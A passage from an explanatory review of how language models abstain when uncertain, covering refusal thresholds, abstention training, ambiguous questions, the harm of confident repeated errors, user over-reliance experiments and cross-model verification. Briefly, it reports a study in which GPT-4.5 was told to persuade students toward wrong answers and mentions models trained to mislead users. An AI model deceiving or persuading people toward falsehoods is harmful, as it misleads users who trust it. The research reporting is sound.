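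Their first definition of difficulty was the model's own uncertainty, which would classify questions the model got confidently wrong as easy. They therefore repeated the test using another model's uncertainty to define difficulty, and the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. Even this definition might not help with a common myth, because the question would still count as easy if the second model had learned the same myth.

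The full method, which requires every group to meet the limit at once, had no violations for Qwen or Llama. The average risk fell to 1.8% for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama, with coverage of about 48% for both. In the invented example, the risk never fell below 7%. Few of the most confident answers were wrong on these fairly easy questions, so a strict threshold was worth the extra refusals. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the same method made Qwen and Gemma refuse every question.

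A threshold can also fail when the prompt changes. For Qwen, a threshold calibrated on an ordinary prompt gave a risk of 7.3%. When Salem and colleagues kept this threshold but switched to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the risk rose to 20.3%, even though coverage fell from 87% to 67%. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7% but reduced coverage to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally changed almost nothing.

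Moving a threshold to a new dataset can also make the system refuse too much. With thresholds calibrated on MMLU-Pro, Llama answered 29% of the ARC questions, and Qwen and Gemma answered none. Llama answered 70% with a threshold calibrated on ARC itself. It answered 28% when calibration used 50 marked ARC answers and 70% when it used 500, so a few hundred marked examples solved most of the problem.

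Thresholds sometimes transfer reasonably well between benchmarks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calibrated thresholds on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, another benchmark of long factual answers. The trade-off was less favourable than on LongFact, but the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets. The two benchmarks measure similar things, and the paper does not claim that every threshold would transfer this well.

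No threshold can help much if a model is mostly wrong on new material. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small models that mark names in financial text and counted a sentence as wrong if it contained any error.

| Test text | Risk when always answering | Effect of refusing uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 34.3% | Below 2% at 40% coverage |
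| Somewhat different | 58.8% | About 15–25% at low coverage |
| Very different | About 95% | No usefully large set of sentences without errors |

The confidence score is very good at finding correct sentences in familiar text, but in the most unfamiliar text even a perfect score could find only 1 correct sentence out of every 20.

### Training a model to refuse

A developer can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". Ordinary grading gives no credit for this reply, so guessing scores better. OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucinations shows how much models can differ in how often they decline to answer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is graded with refusals and wrong answers counted separately.

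| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Risk among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The newer model gives about a third as many wrong answers as the older one, and its accuracy is only two points lower, so its refusals are mostly well chosen. But when it answers, it is still wrong more than half the time. SimpleQA is unusually hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

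Zhang and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with applying a threshold to its answers. They split the risk at coverage *c* into parts:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis,

where *r*₀ is the risk before any refusals, *G*ₐₙₛ is the number of extra right answers gained by training, divided by the number of questions answered, and *G*_dis is the share of refusals that prevent an error. A threshold changes no answers, so *G*ₐₙₛ is 0. For the loose threshold in the invented example, *G*_dis is 133/213, or 0.62, and the formula gives 0.254 − 0 − 0.169 = 0.085, the 8.5% in the table.

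TruthRL is a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, an average of 84% of its refusals prevented an error. The figure was 85% for a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, set to answer the same share of questions, and 59% for a threshold on token probabilities. TruthRL still had a lower risk than either threshold because the training also improved the model's answers, with an average *G*ₐₙₛ of 5 points.

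Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and then applied a threshold to a probe's score. The table gives the risk for Qwen3-8B when each method answers the same share of questions.

| Questions | Coverage | TruthRL | Original model, semantic entropy threshold | Model trained for accuracy, probe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.5% | 37.3% | 41.1% | 33.3% |
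| PopQA | 20.1% | 31.5% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| TriviaQA | 78.1% | 15.4% | 18.8% | 14.2% |

The combined method performed best on Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, its average risk was slightly higher than TruthRL's. But a threshold has another advantage because an operator can adjust it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with different rewards for abstaining, from −0.5 to 0.5, TruthRL's coverage changed by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A medical service and a trivia game that wanted different levels of caution could not easily share one TruthRL model.

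On PopQA, the best method is still wrong on a quarter of its answers after refusing four questions in five. Zhang and colleagues did not sort these errors by type. But the semantic entropy threshold keeps the answers that vary least between samples, so at 20% coverage many of the errors it lets through are probably wrong answers that the model repeats across samples.

Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but often weakened the model's own confidence signals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy fell substantially on some datasets. The probe's AUROC fell little because the researchers retrained it on the new model. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. As shown earlier, rewards like this favour always giving the most likely answer.

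### Questions with more than one right answer

A threshold also refuses right answers, sometimes because a question has several correct readings and the sampled answers vary between them.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" as an example. Valid answers include 256, the total number of levels, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor trained on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. The paper's version, which also estimates how ambiguous the question is, put that chance at 0.0%. It gave a 1.2% chance of error for the model's answer to "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", whose only accepted answer is 14.

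Across the tests, error rates rose clearly with uncertainty on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that people labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.54 on unambiguous questions and 0.30 on ambiguous ones. More than half of the search questions AmbigQA draws on are ambiguous.

Uncertainty on an ambiguous question can indicate a real risk of error, because these questions are somewhat harder for the model as well as open to more than one answer. Qwen3-14B got 54.8% of the unambiguous questions right and 49.7% of the ambiguous ones, even though the grader accepted any of several answers to the ambiguous ones.

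Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how ambiguous a question is, and combined the estimate with six uncertainty scores. For Qwen3-14B, this raised semantic entropy's PRR from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When the predictor already used all six scores, the best gains were much smaller, from 0.56 to 0.57 and from 0.79 to 0.81.

Part of the gain may have nothing to do with ambiguity. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's PRR rose less with the ambiguity labels themselves (to 0.67) than with the network's estimates of those labels, although the estimates were not very accurate (an AUROC of 0.62). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The estimate could also carry other information about how hard a question is. The researchers chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA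 questions they report results for, and acknowledge that the scores may be optimistic as a result.

An ambiguous question can also produce a confident error. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A model that always interprets "phones" as mobile phones would give the same unhelpful answer in every sample, so neither a refusal threshold nor an uncertainty estimate based on how much the answers vary would flag it. The system could ask the user which they meant, but it would first have to detect that the question has two readings.

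### What a perfectly calibrated score leaves

Better calibration would remove some of these problems, but not all of the errors. If a score is perfectly calibrated, the risk among the answers given is

risk = 1 − (average confidence of the answers given).

If the answers above a threshold have an average confidence of 95%, one in twenty would be wrong. That is about 39 of 787 answers, compared with 67 in the invented example.

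A stricter threshold raised the risk in the last row of the first table, but this cannot happen with a perfectly calibrated score. Whether a stricter threshold then lowers the risk depends on how the scores are spread. If half of the answers have a confidence of 99% and half have 91%, keeping only the first half lowers the risk from 5% to 1%. If they all have 95%, every threshold either keeps them all or refuses them all, so the wrong 5% cannot be separated from the rest. The risk reaches zero only if the model is fully certain of some answers and always right about them.

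Giving these answers can still be the right decision. Under Kalai and colleagues' grading with a confidence target of 90%, twenty answers, each given with 95% confidence, would on average earn 19 points and lose 9, so the model should answer all twenty even though one is probably wrong. They suggest checking this behaviour by setting several targets and comparing how often the model is right and wrong at each.

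If confidence is the share of samples that give the same answer, the remaining errors are wrong answers that the model gives almost every time. Correct answers with 95% confidence are repeated just as often, so drawing more samples would measure the 95% more precisely but would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

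## Are the errors that get through the most harmful ones?

When a system refuses uncertain answers, the errors that still get through are mostly ones the model repeats. Sebastian Farquhar, lead author of the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, has said that the most dangerous AI failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic". The University of Oxford quoted him in its June 2024 announcement, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*. He was speaking about AI failures in general, and the paper's examples include models that training has led to mislead their users, a more serious case than a wrong answer about a drug. The announcement also suggests using the method where "careless errors" have serious consequences, as in law and medicine, so the Oxford group didn't treat the arbitrary errors that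 the method detects as harmless.

### From a wrong answer to harm

The expected harm from an error is roughly

harm = (number of people who receive the wrong answer) × (chance that a recipient acts on it before anyone finds the mistake) × (cost of acting on it).

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for the target of sotorasib. If the model answers G12D in a third of its responses, about 333 people get the wrong target. If it answers G12D every time, all 1,000 do. Each person who acts on the answer faces the same harm in both cases, because the false answer is the same. Likewise, an arbitrary error about a drug dose can hurt a patient as badly as a repeated one. Repetition changes how many people receive the error, and perhaps how many of them notice it.

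Total harm over many questions also depends on how common each kind of error is, and Farquhar and colleagues judged confabulations to be a principal category. In the previous section's invented example, the model's 1,000 answers included 150 inconsistent errors and 50 consistent ones, so a consistent error would have to do three times as much harm as an inconsistent one for the two groups to cause equal damage. The loose threshold left 20 inconsistent errors and 47 consistent ones, so an inconsistent error would then have to do more than twice as much harm as a consistent one. Farquhar's claim could therefore be false for a model without a filter and true for the same model with one.

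### Do people notice a confident wrong answer?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. They controlled whether Theta was right and whether it gave an explanation or links to sources. The table shows how often participants submitted Theta's answer as their own.

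| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer often looked more plausible. The same may happen when a model has learned a common misconception, because many users will already half believe it.

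Participants were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, agreeing with 69.7% of these responses compared with 83.3% of wrong responses with consistent explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. A user who asks again and gets a different answer would see a similar warning sign, but not if the model repeats the same error.

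Hedging can also make people more cautious. Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) describes an experiment by Vaughan and others in which participants agreed less often with AI answers to medical questions when the answers included the phrase "I'm not sure, but...". A more impersonal statement of uncertainty had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant.

These experiments used single responses. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once people have some experience with an assistant. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The students did not know that the researchers had told the model which answer to argue for.

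In one experiment, the assistant got the first four questions all right for some students and all wrong for others. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answer after each conversation | Students never learned the right answers |
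|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment, where students were unsure about the fifth question, the always-right assistant persuaded 90% of them and the always-wrong assistant persuaded 89%. Students rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often, but they still followed it.

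A model that repeats one false answer is usually right about other things, so the "always right" row is the closer comparison. Students who had seen the assistant be right four times gave up a correct answer more often than students who couldn't check its record. A refusal threshold could have a similar effect, because users who see fewer mistakes have more reason to trust the next answer.

The experiment probably overstates how persuasive an ordinary confident error would be. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible. Only 17% of students switched when the assistant just stated an answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. The groups in the table were also small, about 40 to 60 students each, and no one in the experiment saw a filter approve an answer.

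### How much could lost vigilance cost?

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that people who trust AI more catch fewer serious mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse.

In the invented example, the model gives 200 wrong answers without the filter and 67 with it. Suppose users always find the mistake when they check an answer. If they used to check half of all answers, they acted on 100 errors. With the filter, they act on at most 67, even if they stop checking altogether. Reduced checking can therefore outweigh the filter's benefit only if users used to check more than about two thirds of the answers.

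The participants in the Theta experiment checked much less than that. They opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where Theta offered any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, only 37.0% of participants who opened a source got the question right, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. For people like these, a filter would almost certainly do more good than harm. The risk is greater for a specialist who verifies nearly everything, because a filter could make them less vigilant.

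The filter lowers the number of consistent errors only from 50 to 47, so it does almost nothing to offset a loss of vigilance. If users check 40% of the answers instead of half, the number of consistent errors they act on rises from 25 to about 28. The filter can therefore reduce total harm while slightly increasing the harm from consistent errors.

### A repeated error can be fixed once

An error that everyone receives can also be easier to find. Suppose each wrong answer has a 1% chance of leading someone to report the mistake, which the developer then corrects for everyone. On average, 100 people receive the wrong answer before the correction, whether the model gives it every time or only a third of the time. That takes 100 questions in the first case and about 300 in the second. If people ask the question often enough, repetition makes the harm happen sooner but doesn't increase it.

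A repeated error can affect more people if they are less likely to notice it. Two colleagues who compare answers will discover that a model varies, but if it repeats the same error, their answers will match. If the chance that each affected person reports the error falls from 1% to 0.5%, the average number of people affected before the first report rises from 100 to 200.

Unlike an uncertainty-based detector, an auditor who knows the right answers finds consistent errors most easily. One test is enough to find an error that the model always makes. If an error appears in a third of sampled answers, one test misses it two times in three, and five tests all miss it about 13% of the time. But an audit covers only the questions that someone thought to ask, and an auditor who shares the model's misconception will mark the wrong answer correct.

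### Severity in medicine

Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describe semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows" and recommend sending low-confidence outputs to clinicians. Under that rule, a clinician may never review a dangerous answer that the model gives consistently, because its semantic entropy would be low.

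There is evidence that medical errors get past such scores. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured agreement and entropy across repeated samples from o1, a Gemini Pro model and two DeepSeek models. All four were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were worse. Filtering answers by the model's stated confidence may not work better. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model tested stated more than 80% confidence whether its answer was right or wrong, though token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

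Accuracy and confidence do not show which errors would hurt a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) graded the potential severity of models' errors on cases in which primary-care doctors consult specialists. Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the model. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test or treatment, accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. It also reports that the NOHARM benchmark has 1,100 tasks and 12,747 expert annotations.

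The methods for long answers described earlier score only the claims an answer contains, so they can't detect omissions, such as a test the answer never mentions. This is true whether the error is consistent or arbitrary. Artsi and colleagues summarize a comparison in which GPT-4 found 80 clinically relevant drug interactions and established software found 280. For combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening its QT interval, the counts were 8 and 85. Asking GPT-4 specifically about this risk raised its count only to 19. Its output also varied when researchers repeated identical queries, so a model's answers can vary and still miss most of the same risks each time.

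Refusing to answer can also be harmful. Doing nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, more than the worst model. Someone therefore needs to take over the case when a safety gate withholds advice.

Hallucination rates also depend on how severe an error must be to count. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a brand of dental bracket. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination under the broadest definition, often a citation that the researchers couldn't verify. Only 65 (13.0%) contained something that could change a patient's treatment, such as an account of an invented clinical protocol.

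The consequential errors were concentrated in a few questions, and different models tended to make them on the same ones. Eight questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of tooth movement, all containing invented details, accounted for 28 of the 65 consequential responses. If this held in ordinary use, an audit could remove a large share of the harm by finding a few such questions. But the researchers' coding rules produced part of the concentration, because only a question with an invented detail could count as leading to an invented protocol. Each model answered each question only once, so the study doesn't show whether a model would have repeated its errors.

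### Does confidence fall as severity rises?

No published study appears to have sorted a model's errors both by severity and by whether the model repeats them, so the claim that the errors a filter lets through are the most harmful rests mainly on argument. The closest evidence, from medical studies that compare severity with some measure of confidence, is mixed.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) measured how many questions about medical images a system could answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. It then weighted questions 1, 3 or 9 according to the harm a wrong answer could do. For example, if eight answers to low-harm questions and two to high-harm questions pass a threshold, and one of the high-harm answers is wrong, the ordinary error rate is 10%, but the weighted rate is 9/(8 + 18), or about 35%.

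With these weights and a limit of 20%, the share of the workload that a system could answer roughly halved on the SLAKE dataset, whichever confidence score it used. The share rose slightly on another dataset, GMAI-MMBench. So on SLAKE, the scores did not rank enough of the high-harm errors at the bottom to offset their weight, possibly because the high-harm questions were harder. A language model drafted the weights and the authors reviewed them, and the calculation assumed a perfect choice of threshold.

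*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) directly counted clinically severe errors held with more than 80% confidence. Recalibration and abstention together removed nearly all of them where the original model was overconfident, but the area under the risk–coverage curve didn't improve. The method lowered many answers' scores below the threshold but, like the rescaling described earlier, didn't separate wrong answers from right ones any better.

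A model can also avoid the most harmful errors even when its confidence score is not very informative. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with two specialists in predicting which patients would lose blood flow to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm. The model's average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. But it wrongly gave a low-risk rating to only 3.3% to 11.7% of the patients who later developed the complication, depending on the phase of the illness, compared with 11.7% to 23.3% for the specialists. It did this by rarely rating anyone low risk, so it overestimated the danger for many patients who stayed well.

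Allaf and Ozcan tested whether models expressed less doubt in their more harmful answers. Among responses to questions with invented details, 59 of the 175 without hedging were clinically consequential, compared with 1 of the 50 with hedging. But their definition of an invented protocol excluded hedged answers, so this difference was almost guaranteed. The only errors unaffected by this problem were seven wrong numerical claims, such as incorrect values for a treatment. One was among the 57 hedged responses (1.8%) and six were among the 443 unhedged ones (1.4%). Seven errors are too few to show whether hedging becomes more or less common as the stakes rise.

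## What other evidence can expose a confident error?

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, more samples will not reveal the mistake. Exposing it takes evidence that would be different if the answer were right. That evidence can come from a second model that doesn't make the same mistake. It may also be found in the first model's activations or in a reliable reference work that gives the right answer.

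### Comparing answers with a second model

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, sampled ten answers to each question from the model under test and ten from another model, the verifier. A small entailment model scored pairs of answers from 0 to 1 by how fully one entailed the other. The method reduces these scores to two numbers:

self-disagreement = 1 − average score over pairs of the first model's answers

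cross-disagreement = 1 − average score over pairs with one answer from each model

Suppose that, on the sotorasib question, the first model answers G12D ten times, while the verifier answers G12C nine times and G12D once. If a pair of matching answers scores 1 and any other pair scores 0, self-disagreement is 0 and cross-disagreement is 0.9. If the first model had correctly answered G12C ten times, self-disagreement would still be 0, but cross-disagreement would be only 0.1.

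Xue and colleagues first tested how well self-disagreement alone could predict errors. They trained a neural network on the full set of scores among the first model's own answers, and it only slightly outperformed the best existing formulas. A better measure of self-disagreement would therefore gain little. Adding a verifier helped more. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the largest average gain in AUROC was 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

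Using a 70-billion-parameter model to check one with 7 billion adds about ten times the computation of sampling the small model alone, so Xue and colleagues proposed consulting the verifier only when self-disagreement is intermediate. Their rule accepts answers with low self-disagreement and flags those with high self-disagreement. It would accept G12D in the example above, because the ten samples agree. The reduction in computation is also modest. To keep 95% of the gain in AUROC, the verifier still had to check between 72% and 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

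In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) argue that this rule trusts the answers where a second opinion is most useful. They used five post-trained models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and took two answers from each model instead of ten from one. Epistemic uncertainty here means doubt about whether the right model is answering, and they define it as cross-disagreement minus self-disagreement. In the sotorasib example, it is 0.9 for the wrong answer and 0.1 for the right one.

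Across ten pooled tasks, among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The difference shrank as self-disagreement rose. This is direct evidence that other models can expose confident errors. But the tasks ranged from translation, where the models were right more than 90% of the time, to news summaries, where they were right about a quarter of the time, so part of the difference could come from how hard the tasks were.

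The benefit was smaller for a system that refuses uncertain answers. The table compares refusing based on self-disagreement alone with refusing based on cross-disagreement, which is the sum of self-disagreement and epistemic uncertainty. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Questions | Accuracy at 80% coverage, self-disagreement | Accuracy at 80% coverage, cross-disagreement | AURC, self-disagreement | AURC, cross-disagreement |
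|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% | 0.254 | 0.208 |
| Natural Questions | 57.2% | 57.5% | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 73.0% | 0.220 | 0.195 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve fell on all four sets, so the ranking improved. But accuracy rose by at most three points when the system answered 80% of the questions, so most of the improvement must come at lower coverage. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, accuracy at 80% coverage fell. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this weak result to correct answers that models word differently. Misconceptions that all five models learned would also weaken the result.

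Cross-model comparison also helped with larger commercial models. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is still close to chance.

### Letting a second model read the answer

A verifier doesn't have to write anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question and the first model's answer, and compute the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. Their main score, cross-model perplexity, is

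CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ ln P_verifier(token *t* | question, earlier tokens of the answer)),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. If the verifier gives all three tokens of an answer a probability of 0.9, the score is 1.1. If it gives the last one only 0.01, the score is 5.0. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that year a low probability. The right year is 1941.

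The table gives the average AUROC for pairs of models in which the verifier was at least five points more accurate than the first model.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 | Verifier reads the answer |
| P(True) from the verifier | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Verifier reads the answer |
| Whether the verifier's own answer matches | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Verifier writes an answer |
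| Semantic entropy of the first model | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | First model writes ten answers |

Having the verifier read the model's answer takes little compute, and on multiple-choice questions it worked nearly as well as having the verifier write its own. On school mathematics, writing a separate answer worked far better, partly because an accurate verifier's answers are close to an answer key. Semantic entropy, which needs no second model, did best on TriviaQA. These averages cover all errors, including the many trivia errors that vary between samples, which semantic entropy can detect.

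To see which errors the score detects, Gorbett and Jana sorted the results by which of the two models was wrong. For one pair on MMLU, perplexity was about nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in the other cases. The first model's own token entropy was about the same in every case, so it did not reveal the errors. Perplexity did not rise in the same way when both models were wrong, so the score mainly detects errors that the verifier would not make.

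Using a second model to check answers can do worse than chance. When Qwen2.5-7B checked the answers of Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, while Mistral's own token entropy scored 0.85. Across the model pairs, more accurate verifiers detected errors better on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, where models of similar size from different families checked each other well. Perplexity also penalizes correct answers worded differently from how the verifier would have worded them.

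A verifier may also go along with the answer it is given. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes research in which language models, especially small ones, tended to conform to answers given in the prompt. This is a reason to have the verifier answer the question before it receives the first model's answer, even though that takes more computation.

### How much does the second model add on consistent errors?

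Tan and colleagues, who tested detectors separately on consistent errors, also built a cross-model probe. The verifier reads the question and the answer, and a second probe uses the verifier's activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines both probes:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the verifier's probe),

where the researchers chose λ, between 0 and 1, on separate validation questions. The method needs marked answers for training but only one pass through the verifier per answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

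| Probe | Consistent errors, same training dataset | Consistent errors, other training dataset | Inconsistent errors, same training dataset | Inconsistent errors, other training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model only | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Combined with the verifier | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The verifier improved detection about twice as much for consistent errors as for inconsistent ones. Consistent errors were still harder to detect, but the combined probe closed much of the gap.

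Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ to find out where the gain comes from. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Llama-3.1-70B gave the largest improvement, but its probe scored 0.874 alone, so including the first model's probe added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the first model's probe no weight. Most of the gain from a large verifier therefore probably comes from its greater knowledge. The small verifiers better show the value of a different perspective. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse than the first model's own probe, yet combining them raised the AUROC by 0.02, a small gain on one model and one dataset.

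### How often do two models share an error?

Tan and colleagues built the cross-model probe because consistent errors seemed to be specific to particular models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, which suggests that a second model could expose nine in ten of them. But Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and would get many of these questions right anyway. The 9.6% also includes only errors that Llama made in every sample, so it would leave out an error repeated in 14 of 15 samples.

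In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using published answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

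The two kinds of figure are compatible. If a second model were wrong on 30% of the first model's consistent errors, and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it would repeat 18% of the errors. Requiring all the second model's samples to agree would lower that figure further. Open questions also allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do.

More accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed 60% of the time on Helm when both were wrong. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 74% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by only about five points. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture also agreed more, but accuracy still mattered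 after the researchers controlled for these factors. They cite Goel and colleagues, who independently found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among the strongest models when they judge which of two responses is better. On RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgements, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for different Gemini models (0.40). The errors of a leading model and an open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. A verifier from another company may therefore add little independent evidence if both models are near the frontier. A weaker open model's errors are more independent but also more frequent, and in the same study, more independent evidence did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

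*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) also found more agreement among newer models and among larger ones, but it measured overall agreement, not agreement on errors.

Two frontier models can confidently make the same error. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Models tend to favour some answer positions over others, so Ding measured their agreement against the level those preferences alone would produce.

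| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from position preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not (p = 0.07). Most of the shared errors were confident. On average, about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of the Claude models' samples agreed with the model's majority answer. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, but Ding notes that at least one question probably has the wrong official answer.

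Flawed tests can make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro problems and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer because the test was flawed. Near-unanimous agreement on an answer that differs from the key is therefore a reason to check the key.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Adding models may help more on subjects where their wrong answers differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never unanimously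 wrong on 530 mathematics problems, and were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems. It attributes four of the six to a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram, which is a difference in units more than a false belief.

The earlier example of a system that refuses uncertain answers can show how shared errors affect risk. With the loose threshold, the system gave 720 right answers, 20 inconsistent errors and 47 consistent errors, a risk of 8.5%. Suppose it also refuses every answer that a second model contradicts, which removes 72 of the right answers, 18 of the inconsistent errors and 33 of the consistent errors. The system then gives 664 answers, of which 16 are wrong, so the risk is 2.4%. The medium threshold gave 690 answers with a risk of 7.2%, so adding the second model reduces risk much more per extra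 refusal. In this example, the second model shares 14 of the consistent errors. If it shared 28, the risk would be 4.4%.

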